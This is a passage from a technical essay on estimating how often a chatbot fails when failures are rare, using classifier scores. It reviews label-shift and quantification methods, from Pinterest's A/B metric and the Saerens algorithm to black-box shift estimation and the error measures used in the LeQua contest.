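Changes in the failures themselves, by contrast, distort the estimate more at a strict threshold, because it catches only the most obvious failures. If failures become subtler and their average score drops from 2.5 to 2.3, the estimate at the Max threshold falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%. At a threshold of 3.4, it falls to 0.074%, so the developer would report that the failure rate had dropped by about a quarter when the number of failures had not changed.

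A threshold of 3.4 also produces about 520 flags in a million conversations, compared with more than 106,000 at the Max threshold. If privacy rules allow it, people can read all the flagged conversations and count the real failures. The developer can then estimate the total number of failures by dividing the confirmed count by the TPR, without needing the FPR. If the TPR is measured on 2,000 representative known failures, its relative standard error at this threshold is about 5%.

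## Averaging predicted probabilities after training on enriched data

If a classifier gives each item a probability of being a failure, a developer can estimate prevalence without a threshold by averaging those probabilities. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, credit this method, called probabilistic classify-and-count, to a 2010 paper by Bella and colleagues. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a version of it to measure how experiments change what its users see. This works because Pinterest derives the probabilities from a labelled sample of its own traffic. If the probabilities are learned from enriched data, the average can be more than a hundred times the true prevalence.

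### Pinterest's metric for A/B tests

An A/B test shows different versions of a product to separate groups of users, called arms. Pinterest wants to know what share of the impressions in each arm (an impression is one showing of an item) belongs to categories such as AI-generated content. A language model can label the items, but doing so for every arm every day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each category. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a cheaper metric that Pinterest has used since January 2026:

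1. A language model labels a sample of items from all traffic.
2. Pinterest sorts the scores of an existing classifier into buckets, by default ten of equal width, and uses the labels to estimate what share of the impressions in each bucket belongs to the category.
3. For each arm and day, the logs show what share of impressions falls into each bucket.
4. The estimate for the arm is the sum over buckets of (share of impressions in the bucket) × (rate of the bucket).

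Only the first step needs labels, and Pinterest already collects them for its daily platform-wide measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes that measurement. The metric covers about 250 arms a day, more than 20 times as many as Pinterest could measure with the language model on the same budget.

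Pinterest enriches the labelled sample itself. If it sampled by impressions alone, about 80% of the sample would score below 0.1, and each bucket above 0.3 would hold only about 2%. Pinterest therefore samples items in proportion to impressions times score, which puts at least 7% of the sample in every bucket. It then divides each item's contribution by its selection probability, so over-sampled items count for less. This undoes the enrichment, but it requires knowing the selection probabilities, and a developer who collects failures from complaints doesn't know them.

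Xu and colleagues report three experiments in detail. One filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, one changed only a menu icon, and one targeted a small part of Category 1. The table shows prevalence in the control arm, then in the treatment arm.

| Experiment | Category | Language-model labels | Score buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 3.61% → 2.91% | 3.81% → 2.78% |
| Filter | 2 | 1.32% → 1.01% | 1.36% → 0.87% |
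| Menu icon | 1 | 3.44% → 3.31% | 3.39% → 3.40% |
| Menu icon | 2 | 1.32% → 1.40% | 1.39% → 1.35% |
| Part of Category 1 | 1 | 3.83% → 3.67% | fall of 0.16 points from about 3.8% |

Both methods show that the filters worked and that the icon made no significant difference, but the estimated effect of the filters is about 50% larger with the buckets than with the labels. In the filter experiment, the bucket estimate for Category 2 is 0.87%, which is below the labelled estimate's 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues state that all the bucket estimates lie within these intervals. The filter for that category removed items scoring 0.10 or more, so the estimate for the treatment arm depends heavily on the rate of the lowest bucket.

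In the last experiment, the effect was too small to detect with the language-model labels. The daily bucket estimate was consistently lower in the treatment arm, and a sign test, which compares the number of days with a rise to the number with a fall, gave a p-value below 0.001. Errors in the bucket rates largely cancel between the arms because both use the same rates. However, the sign test treats the days as independent. If the same users stay in each arm throughout, a chance difference between the two groups can push every day's result in the same direction.

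Across about 300 audits, the 95% intervals of the two methods overlapped 96% of the time, so they failed to overlap in about twelve. If both methods were unbiased, with independent errors and equally wide intervals, the intervals would overlap about 99.4% of the time, failing to do so in only about two audits. Both methods also rely on the language model's labels, so the audits can't reveal errors in those labels.

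### When the average equals the prevalence

Suppose that a share r(s) of the items with score s are failures. The prevalence is then the average of r(s) over all items, whereas probabilistic classify-and-count reports the average of s. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = average of [s − r(s)].

If the classifier is calibrated on the deployment population, r(s) = s at every score and the error is zero. Otherwise, the average is right only if overestimates at some scores happen to cancel underestimates at others.

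Label shift makes it possible to say when they cancel. Let m₁ be the average score of failures and m₀ the average score of harmless items. Under label shift, both stay the same when the prevalence changes, so

average score = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × prevalence.

As with classify-and-count, this straight line gives the true prevalence at only one point unless the classifier is perfect. For a classifier calibrated on a validation set, that point is the set's own prevalence. If 50% of the set are failures, the average predicted probability is correct only when the true prevalence is also 50%.

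The equation has the same form as the one for the flag rate, with m₁ in place of the TPR and m₀ in place of the FPR. Solving it gives the adjusted form of the method:

prevalence = (average score − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2019) tested this formula on product reviews in languages other than the training language. With one of the paper's two methods for transferring a classifier between languages, the formula had the smallest absolute and relative errors of the ten combinations tested. The lowest prevalence tested was 1%.

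### How a 50:50 validation set turns 0.1% into 17%

The classifier in the running example only flags conversations or leaves them unflagged, but a developer can still assign a probability of failure to each outcome. In a validation set with equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations, the classifier flags 80% of the failures and 0.5% of the harmless conversations. Failures therefore make up 0.8/0.805, or 0.994, of the flagged conversations and 0.2/1.195, or 0.167, of the unflagged ones. Used as probabilities, these shares are perfectly calibrated on the validation set.

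In deployment, the classifier flags 0.58% of conversations, so the average is

0.0058 × 0.994 + 0.9942 × 0.167 = 17.2%.

The true failure rate is 0.1%, but the average predicted probability is 17.22%. Nearly all of that average comes from harmless, unflagged conversations, each of which has a predicted failure probability of one sixth. Doubling the true rate would raise the average only to 17.28%.

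The adjusted form recovers the correct rate of 0.1%. Here m₁ is 82.85% and m₀ is 17.15%, so the formula subtracts 17.15% from 17.215% and divides by 65.7%. With only two possible scores, this is the adjusted count in different units, so it gives the same estimate with the same sampling error and is just as sensitive to errors in the measured FPR.

### Correcting probabilities when the prevalence is unknown

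A developer can also correct each item's probability before averaging. Under label shift, changing the prevalence multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every score. If the prevalence is π in the enriched set and q in deployment,

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

This is called prior correction. Changing the failure rate from 50% to 0.1% divides all odds by 999. The odds for a flagged item fall from 160 to 0.16, a probability of 13.8%. The probability for an unflagged item falls from 16.7% to 0.02%. The average is then 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But the formula requires q, which the developer is trying to estimate.

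In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed finding q by repeated correction. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe their algorithm, an example of expectation maximisation:

1. Start with a guess for q.
2. Correct every item's probability as if the guess were right.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the new guess.
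4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

The original version starts from the prevalence in the training data, which is 50% in the running example. The first round therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and returns their average, 17%. The next three rounds give 4.6%, 1.5% and 0.70%.

The estimate changes more slowly as it nears the true value. From a starting guess of 1%, the first two rounds give 0.56% and 0.39%. The estimate is 0.14% after ten rounds and 0.11% after twenty, and it takes about forty to come within 1% of the true value. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.01 percentage points would stop after the tenth round, with an estimate more than 40% too high. If there were no failures at all, starting from 1% would still give an estimate of 0.08% after ten rounds. For a rare class, the stopping threshold therefore has to be much smaller than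 the rate itself.

The slowness is avoidable. The algorithm climbs towards the q that maximises the likelihood, or equivalently the sum over all unlabelled items of

log[ (q/π) × p(x) + ((1 − q)/(1 − π)) × (1 − p(x)) ],

where p(x) is the item's probability under the enriched set. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, so it has no false peaks and standard optimisation software can find its maximum directly. With only flags to work from, the maximum is the adjusted count, or zero if the adjusted count is negative. The likelihood method can therefore improve on the adjusted count only if it has more detailed scores.

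### What detailed scores add

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) investigated in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* why the likelihood method tends to beat methods that correct the classifier's counts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to items of each true class. They showed that using a confusion matrix is a coarse form of calibration that gives every item with the same predicted label the same probability. The likelihood method lost its advantage when they gave it these coarse probabilities. Its mean squared error was two to ten times lower with the detailed ones, depending on the size of the shift. The error also fell in a simulation as they divided the probabilities into more bins.

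For rare failures, how much the likelihood method improves on the adjusted count depends on how well the developer has chosen the threshold. In the previous section's example with two bell curves, a prevalence of 0.1% and a million conversations, the likelihood method has a standard error of about 0.010 percentage points if the curves are known exactly. The adjusted count has a standard error of 0.039 percentage points at the Max threshold and 0.012 at the best threshold.

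Garg and colleagues also split the method's error into two parts: sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled items grows, and error from miscalibration, which more traffic doesn't reduce. In their worked example with a 50:50 training set, the miscalibration error is proportional to the distance between the new prevalence and 50%. It is therefore close to its maximum for a developer who trains on a balanced set and deploys where the prevalence is 0.1%.

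Neural networks often give poorly calibrated probabilities. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities fit a held-out set better. Alexandari and colleagues found that the average probability for a class could still be systematically wrong afterwards. Their method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, also adds a constant for each class. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic curve to the scores.

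The errors reported here are mean squared errors in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old share. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a strong shift and 8,000 items in each dataset, the likelihood method had an error of 0.0080 without calibration and 0.0069 with temperature scaling. A confusion-matrix method had an error of 0.0009. Adding the class constants cut the likelihood method's error to 0.0002, making it the more accurate of the two.

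Even that error corresponds to about 0.15 percentage points of class share, which is one and a half times the failure rate in the running example. The likelihood method's advantage also nearly vanished in the test closest to a rare class, where one handwritten digit made up only 1% of the data. Its error was 0.00052, compared with 0.00055 for the confusion-matrix method. When the digit made up 90% of the data, the likelihood method's error was twelve times smaller than the confusion-matrix method's.

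Alexandari and colleagues recommend setting π to the average predicted probability on the held-out set rather than the share of positive labels in it. Otherwise, if the two differ, the algorithm would estimate a shift even when the prevalence hasn't changed.

### Small calibration errors at low and high scores

Suppose a developer has calibrated the running classifier on deployment traffic, so the correct probabilities are 13.8% for flagged items and 0.02% for unflagged ones. If the probability for unflagged items is 0.12% instead, an error of 0.1 percentage points, the average doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The same error for flagged items would change the average by less than 0.001 points, because unflagged items are about 170 times as common.

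Standard measures of calibration barely reflect such an error. Expected calibration error averages the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, and a value of 0.1 percentage points would normally count as excellent. Card and Smith choose between versions of a classifier by averaging the squared gaps over a few bins, where a gap of 0.1 percentage points contributes about one-millionth. A developer should instead compare the average signed gap to the prevalence. Some scoring systems also have a minimum score. If a language-model judge never gives a probability below 1%, the average can't be below 1% either.

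Checking the low end of the score range takes many labels. Among 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, the developer should expect two failures and has a 13% chance of finding none. About 80,000 labels would bring the standard error down to 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the true prevalence. Pinterest's adaptive buckets merge neighbouring score ranges until each has enough labels and enough positives. This makes the estimates more stable, but the metric no longer reflects changes in the mix of scores within a merged bucket. Selecting items in proportion to their scores also leaves fewer labels at the low end. With equal impressions, a positive that scores 0.001 counts 900 times as much as one that scores 0.9, so a single low-scoring positive can move the estimate.

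The Saerens algorithm is more sensitive to errors at high scores. On the 50:50 set, the correct probability for a flagged item is 99.38%, and the remaining 0.62% reflects how often the classifier flags harmless conversations. If the developer's calibration gives 99.5%, the algorithm converges to a failure rate of 0.22%. If it gives 99.25%, the algorithm converges to zero. An error of about an eighth of a percentage point can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

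Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani also found the algorithm fragile in experiments with text classifiers (*A critical reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm for posterior probability adjustment*, 2020). It improved the estimates only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it converged slowly or not at all, and often made the estimates worse. Concavity doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee fast convergence or, when the probabilities are wrong, a maximum near the true value. Schumacher and colleagues, by contrast, ranked the algorithm among the best methods when there were several classes, especially after tuning the underlying classifier.

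*ELSA* (2023), which proposes another estimator for label shift, points out that different calibration procedures can give different results and that it is hard to know which to use.

The way a developer enriches the data also matters, because prior correction assumes a random sample within each class. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested the algorithm on training sets built by labelling the items that a classifier rated most likely to be relevant, or those it classified with the least certainty. The algorithm did not improve the probabilities in either case. They attribute this to which examples the two procedures select rather than to how much the class shares change. The same problem affects training data whose failures were found through a classifier's earlier flags.

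### What an experiment changes

Pinterest applies one set of bucket rates to every arm, which assumes that an experiment changes how many items receive each score but not the share of positives among items with the same score. Card and Smith argue that this assumption is often better than label shift when annotators assign the labels after reading a text. If the annotators' judgement of a given text doesn't change, the share of positives can change only if the texts do. They call such labels extrinsic and contrast them with intrinsic labels, such as a document's author, which exist before the text and influence it. For extrinsic labels, they recommend averaging well-calibrated probabilities without adjustment.

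Most labels for chatbot failures are extrinsic in this sense. But a classifier reduces each conversation to a score, and the share of failures among conversations with the same score can change even if the annotators are perfectly consistent. Two experiments on the running example, both starting from rates calibrated on deployment traffic, show how much the choice of assumption matters.

| Experiment | True prevalence afterwards | Average with fixed rates | Adjusted count |
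|---|---|---|---|
| A filter removes half of the flagged conversations at random | 0.060% | 0.060% | −0.26% |
| A new model halves all failures, obvious and subtle alike | 0.050% | 0.095% | 0.050% |

The filter doesn't change the share of failures among flagged conversations, so the fixed rates still apply. But it removes half of the false positives, which lowers the FPR and makes the adjusted count negative. Pinterest's filters are similar because they act on the score itself. The new model produces fewer real failures but just as many false positives, so a flagged conversation is less likely to be a real failure. The fixed rates don't account for this change, so a 50% improvement looks like 5%.

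Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of rates can also be wrong for some kinds of content. At the same score, an image in the art section may be more or less likely to be AI-generated than one in home decor. They suggest testing whether the rates differ between segments and, where data are sparse, pulling each segment's rates towards the global ones, but Pinterest has not yet automated the choice. For a chatbot developer comparing two models, it is safer to label a fresh sample from each arm, as Pinterest does in its audits, and to estimate separate rates if the samples show different rates.

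## Black-box shift estimation in image-classification experiments

The likelihood method in the previous section needs well-calibrated probabilities. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed black-box shift estimation, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels, even if they are biased or often wrong. Their opening example is a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them positive. One week in January, it labels 5% of patients positive, and the hospital wants to know the real rate. Lipton and colleagues learned only after submitting the paper that Forman, and epidemiologists in 1966, had used the same kind of estimator.

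### From a confusion matrix to class weights

The method compares a labelled dataset, the source, with an unlabelled one, the target. It makes three assumptions:

1. Label shift holds.
2. Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This fails if, for example, the classifier can't tell two classes apart.

Let C(i, j) be the share of source items that belong to class j and receive the label i. Let w(j) be the weight of class j, which is its share of the target divided by its share of the source. If a class is three times as common in the target, its weight is 3. Under label shift, the classifier labels the members of that class just as it did before, so each cell for the class is also three times as large. Adding up the cells for one predicted label gives

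share of target items labelled i = Σ over j of C(i, j) × w(j).

There is one such equation for each label. The developer can measure everything in them except the weights, by counting labels in both datasets. Writing q for the list of predicted shares in the target, the solution is

w = C⁻¹ q,

and each class's target share is its source share times its weight. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as both datasets grow.

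With two classes, this method and the adjusted count give the same estimate from the same data, including the same negative values. If π is the share of failures in the source, the cell for flagged failures is TPR × π, and the cell for flagged harmless items is FPR × (1 − π). Multiplying each cell by its weight replaces the source share with the target share, so the equation for flagged items becomes the flag-rate equation from which the adjusted count is derived. The equation for unflagged items adds no new information.

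Suppose the developer in the running example uses a source set with equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations. The equations are

0.005795 = 0.4 × w(failure) + 0.0025 × w(harmless)

0.994205 = 0.1 × w(failure) + 0.4975 × w(harmless),

and the weights are 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for harmless conversations. Half of 0.002 is 0.1%, the true failure rate.

The weights make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the validation set happens to contain eleven false positives instead of ten, both weights change by about 0.0013. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the harmless weight but nearly two-thirds of the failure weight, so the estimated failure rate also falls by nearly two-thirds.

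Lipton and colleagues also use the weights to retrain the classifier for the target, counting each source item in proportion to its class weight. They note that the estimated weights of classes that are rare in the target can be negative, and they set these to zero. Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian version avoids negative values. For a failure detector, a weight of zero would remove every failure from the training data. Even the correct weight of 0.002 would make 2,000 labelled failures count as four. The retrained classifier would probably flag almost nothing, which is the most accurate policy when even a flagged conversation has only a 13.8% chance of being a failure, but would make the classifier useless for finding failures.

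### What the error bound implies about enrichment

A matrix's smallest singular value, σ, is the smallest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Inverting the matrix turns that factor into 1/σ, so a small σ means that small errors in the measured shares can become large errors in the weights. If σ is zero, the matrix has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

squared error of the weights ≤ (constant / σ²) × [‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m],

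where n is the number of labelled source items, m the number of unlabelled target items, k the number of classes and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights. The bound applies once n exceeds 80 × log n / σ².

A rare class in the source makes σ small however good the classifier is. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class. In the pneumonia example it would be 0.001, and the bound would apply only with about 1.7 billion labelled X-rays. For the running classifier and a source set in which 0.1% of conversations are failures, σ is about 0.0008 and the bound applies only with 2.7 billion labelled conversations. With a 50:50 source set, σ is 0.38 and about 4,700 labelled conversations are enough for the bound to apply.

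Lipton and colleagues recommend a source set with equal class shares when nothing is known about the target. The bound seems to support such enrichment strongly, but it applies to the weights, and a developer wants to estimate the prevalence. The table compares three ways to allocate 4,000 labels, using the delta method from the antibody section and assuming a million unlabelled conversations and a true failure rate of 0.1%.

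| Failures among the 4,000 | σ | True failure weight | Standard error of that weight | Standard error of the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.1%) | 0.0008 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 points |
| 40 (1%) | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 points |
| 2,000 (50%) | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.20 points |

Increasing the number of failures from 4 to 2,000 makes the standard error of the weight about 360 times smaller, but the weight itself becomes 500 times smaller. The prevalence estimate is therefore less precise, because the 50:50 set has only half as many harmless conversations from which to estimate the FPR.

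Some enrichment is still worthwhile. In a random sample of 4,000 conversations, there is a 4% chance that the classifier catches no failures, because it misses them all or the sample contains none. The measured TPR is then zero or undefined, and the estimate is meaningless. Including a few dozen failures practically removes this risk. If every label costs the same, the standard error is smallest with about 23 failures and 3,977 harmless conversations, although it hardly changes between 10 failures and 100. Beyond that point, it is better to label more harmless conversations. None of these source sets removes the main uncertainty, which is how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations in deployment.

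The matrix can also be singular because the classifier never predicts a rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing the predicted labels with predicted probabilities, which may still differ between the classes. With two classes, this gives the adjusted form of probabilistic classify-and-count. They also suggest merging classes, so a platform that can't estimate two rare harms separately might still estimate their combined rate.

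### Testing for a shift

Under the three assumptions, the two datasets have the same class shares if and only if their predicted labels have the same distribution. A developer can therefore test for a shift by comparing the classifier's outputs, which is much easier than comparing whole images or conversations. Lipton and colleagues use standard two-sample tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

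One experiment used three sets of 20,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first set was used to train a small neural network, and the other two served as the source and target data. Some of the fives were then removed from the training and source sets. When none were removed, the test for shift gave false alarms at the intended rate. When half were removed, it detected the shift more reliably than a leading test that compares the images themselves. Training the network for longer improved detection further.

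A chatbot developer can usefully compare two periods of deployment, but not an enriched source set with deployment traffic, because the share of failures in those two differs by design (the flag rate would be 40% in one and 0.58% in the other). With a million conversations in each period, a test at the 5% level would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.14%. However, a rise in the FPR from 0.50% to 0.53% would be just as likely to trigger it. Lipton and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the test can detect changes other than label shift.

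### Estimation on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lipton and colleagues then tested how accurate the estimates were. On MNIST, they kept the ten digits equally common in the source data and drew their shares in the target data at random, using three settings that ranged from nearly even to very uneven. They compared their method with kernel mean matching, which weights the source images to make them resemble the target images. As the datasets grew, the error of black-box shift estimation fell faster than that of kernel mean matching. Kernel mean matching was also too slow for more than about 8,000 images, so they could not run it on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

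"Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors" compares a CIFAR-10 classifier retrained with the estimated weights to one trained without weights. One series of tests gave a single class a share from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%, and split the rest evenly among the other nine, repeating this for each of the ten classes. Another series drew 20 sets of target shares at each of several degrees of unevenness. The paper reports that the correction improved predictions.

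These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. In the first CIFAR-10 series, the smallest non-zero class share was about 1.1%, for each of the other nine classes when the chosen class made up 90%. That is eleven times the failure rate in the running example. The very uneven mixtures include rarer classes, but errors on those classes barely affect either measure of success, accuracy or squared error in the weights. Accuracy depends mainly on the common classes. In the running example, estimating no failures at all would give a squared error of only four millionths in each weight, less than a two-hundredth of the 0.0009 that Alexandari and colleagues measured for a confusion-matrix method on CIFAR-10.

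### Shrinking the estimate towards no shift

With few labelled items, the measured confusion matrix can be nearly singular by chance, and inverting it can then give wildly wrong weights. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduce this risk by pulling the weights towards 1, which means no change in the class shares. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ and proceed in two steps:

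1. Find the θ that minimises ‖Cθ − (q − C1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖, where 1 is a list of ones and Δ reflects the uncertainty about the matrix. The first term measures how badly θ fits the data, and the second penalises large shifts.
2. Set the weights to 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means less trust in the estimate.

Their error bound doesn't require a minimum number of labelled items and is smaller than Lipton and colleagues' bound by a factor of k. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images in each dataset, their method gave more accurate weights than plain inversion, and they report errors up to ten times smaller for large shifts. In the most uneven target mixtures, it also clearly improved the F-measure averaged over the classes, which counts rare classes as much as common ones. This average is more relevant to rare failures than overall accuracy is, but it measures how well the retrained classifier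 labels individual images, not how well the method estimates a small share.

A second test, on MNIST, used only 1,000 source images, and five digits each made up 1% of them. The digits were equally common in the target. With very few target images, the retrained classifier was most accurate when the weights were ignored (λ = 0). An intermediate λ was best for 10 to 500 target images, and full weights were best for more than 1,000. A chatbot developer faces the opposite shift, because failures are common in the enriched source and rare in the target.

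With an enriched source, "no shift" is a poor guess. After the second step, the estimated prevalence is

(1 − λ) × source share + λ × estimate before shrinking.

With a 50:50 source set and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages 0.6% when λ is 0.99 and 5.1% when λ is 0.9. To keep this bias below a tenth of the true rate, λ would have to be above 0.9998.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a rule that avoids this mistake by setting λ to 1 when the target sample is large enough for the size of shift the user expects. In the running example, a handful of conversations would be enough. The penalty in the first step wouldn't affect the estimate either, because when neither term is squared, a small penalty leaves the exact solution unchanged. In the running example, Δ would have to exceed about 0.39 to have any effect, while the error in a matrix measured on 4,000 labels is typically around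 0.01. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues chose the unsquared form because a squared penalty may shrink large shifts too much. Used as intended, their method would therefore return the ordinary adjusted count and wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about false positives. The risk comes from choosing λ by hand or from using a squared penalty, which always shrinks the estimate.

Shrinking towards no shift makes more sense if the source is a random sample of recent traffic. The developer can then estimate the failure rate directly from the labels. With 4,000 labels, this estimate has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the adjusted count. Shrinkage moves the result towards the direct estimate, which is better unless the failure rate has changed a lot since the sample was taken. A developer with an enriched source could get a similar benefit by shrinking towards the rate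 found in an earlier audit, which amounts to using a prior.

### Rare target classes in recent work

Recent work on label shift pays more attention to uncertainty but still includes little on prevalences near 0.1%. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) presents a method for developers who have labelled examples of only one class. The method outperformed existing ones especially when that class was rare in the source data, but a class that is rare in the source may not be rare in the target.

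Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that their method consistently beat the likelihood method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It starts with the items that the classifier labels most confidently and uses their class shares to correct the next item's probabilities. It then adds that item's most likely class to the count and moves on to the next. The final estimate is a count of most likely classes, which is a serious weakness for rare failures. In the running example, no conversation has more than a 13.8% chance of being a failure once the probabilities are correct, so the most likely class is always "harmless" and the count of failures is zero.

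Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, replace the single estimate with a confidence region. They calculate an exact binomial interval for every cell of the confusion matrix and for the share of target predictions in each class. The region contains all non-negative weights that are consistent with some values inside those intervals, and they use linear programming to find the lowest and highest possible weight for each class. If label shift holds, the region has at least the stated coverage at any sample size. They also prove that the resulting weight intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that carries the same uncertainty through each step of solving the equations.

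In the running example, with a 50:50 source set of 4,000 conversations, the 95% region allows failure weights from 0 to about 0.011, or prevalences from 0 to 0.56%. The upper limit is barely below the raw flag rate of 0.58% and above the 0.44% upper limit from Lang and Reiczigel's interval. The guarantee widens the region because the method divides the permitted 5% error among six intervals and then allows all six quantities to take their worst values at once.

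Li and colleagues tested the method on text and image datasets with up to 24 classes and simulated shifts of different sizes. In the most extreme setting with ten classes, the most common class made up 98.9% of the target on average, the second 1.1%, and the others almost nothing. The linear programs never failed, even with many shares near zero. But most of these classes were absent rather than rare, and the experiments measured the width of the intervals, not the error in the estimated shares.

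They also used the weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels for an item, designed to include the true label at least 90% of the time. On a collection of news articles with images, sets based on the ordinary weight estimates fell short of 90% under the most extreme shifts, while sets based on the confidence regions reached it.

The rarest class in their study comes from nuImages, a collection of street photographs for self-driving cars, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. People on personal mobility devices, such as scooters, made up 389 of 95,512 labelled objects in Singapore but only 1 of 52,563 in Boston, a weight of 0.0047. A random sample of 8,000 Boston objects would have about an 86% chance of containing none. Prediction sets based on the true weights covered less than 90% of the Boston objects, so label shift probably didn't hold between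 the two cities. The sets based on confidence regions did reach 90%, but a method could leave the personal mobility class out of every prediction set and lose only 0.002 percentage points of coverage.

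## Contests and error measures for comparing quantifiers

Researchers who propose a quantification method often compare it only with methods from their own field, on data they chose. A contest tests every method on the same data with the same error measure. LeQua, which ran in 2022 and 2024, was the first contest devoted entirely to quantification. Its results are good evidence about which methods stay accurate when prevalence changes a lot, but they provide little evidence about classes as rare as one in a thousand.

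### How LeQua tested the methods

*LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) describes the plan for a contest using Amazon product reviews. In the binary task, contestants estimated the share of reviews in a sample that were positive (four or five stars) rather than negative (one or two). In the multiclass task, they estimated the shares of 28 product categories. Each task had two versions, one with the raw text and one with the reviews already converted to vectors.

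Contestants received 5,000 labelled reviews for the binary task, about 77% of them positive, and 20,000 for the multiclass task. They also had 1,000 practice samples for each task. They then estimated the class shares in 5,000 test samples, each with 250 reviews in the binary task and 1,000 in the multiclass task.

The organisers used the artificial-prevalence protocol. For each sample, they first chose the class shares, then drew reviews at random from each class to match. Earlier studies had often taken the shares from a grid, such as multiples of 5% from 0% to 100%. This grid has 21 combinations for two classes but more than ten million for ten classes. LeQua's organisers instead drew the shares at random, with every possible combination equally likely.

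### Four error measures near zero

Absolute error (AE) is the distance between the estimated and true shares, averaged over the classes. With two classes, both are wrong by the same amount, so AE is simply the error in the prevalence. The other common measures are

- relative absolute error (RAE) = average over classes of |estimated share − true share| / true share;
- normalised absolute error (NAE) = AE / the largest AE possible for the same true shares;
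- Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD) = Σ over classes of true share × log(true share / estimated share).

The table shows error scores for three estimates of a true failure rate of 0.1%. It leaves out NAE because NAE is almost identical to AE at this prevalence.

| Estimate | AE | Relative error for failures | RAE | KLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0105 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
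| 1.1% | 1 point | 10 | 5.0 | 0.0077 |

If the true rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 1.1% is eleven times too high, but its absolute error (AE) of one percentage point would be an excellent result in most published tests. Always answering zero has an even lower AE of 0.1 points. Relative absolute error (RAE) shows how serious the overestimate is, although averaging over both classes halves the relative error from 10 to about 5. But RAE gives the same score to a useless answer of zero and an estimate of twice the true rate.

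Relative error also rewards low guesses, because it can't exceed 1 for an underestimate but has no limit for an overestimate. Suppose a developer considers failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. Estimating 0.1% gives an average relative error of 3.3, estimating 0.01% gives 0.63, and estimating zero gives 1. The developer therefore gets the best average score by reporting the lowest of the three rates, which is a poor incentive for safety monitoring.

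### What smoothing does to the relative score

RAE is undefined when a class is absent, because it divides by the true share. LeQua's organisers avoid this by adding a small constant to every true and estimated share,

ε = 1 / (2 × sample size),

and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out, so the relative error for a class becomes |estimated share − true share| / (true share + ε). The next table shows how the score for failures depends on the sample size.

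| Sample size | ε | True 0.1%, estimate 1.1% | True 0.1%, estimate 0 | True 0, estimate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 6.7 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9.5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 10 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

The last column is the most sensitive. When a sample contains no failures, an estimate of 0.1% gives an error a thousand times as large on a million conversations as on a thousand, so one such sample could determine a method's average score.

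In LeQua's binary task, the smoothing constant ε is 0.2%, twice the failure rate in the running example. If a method overestimates by 2.4 percentage points on a sample with no positive reviews, its RAE is about 6. The same error on an evenly split sample gives an RAE of 0.048, so the sample with no positives counts as much as about 125 balanced ones.

### Sebastiani's axioms

Sebastiani, one of LeQua's organisers, compared error measures in 2020 against a set of axioms, which are formal properties that a measure may or may not have. Some are uncontroversial. The error should be zero for a perfect estimate, positive for any other, and larger when the estimate is further from the truth. The following are harder to combine:

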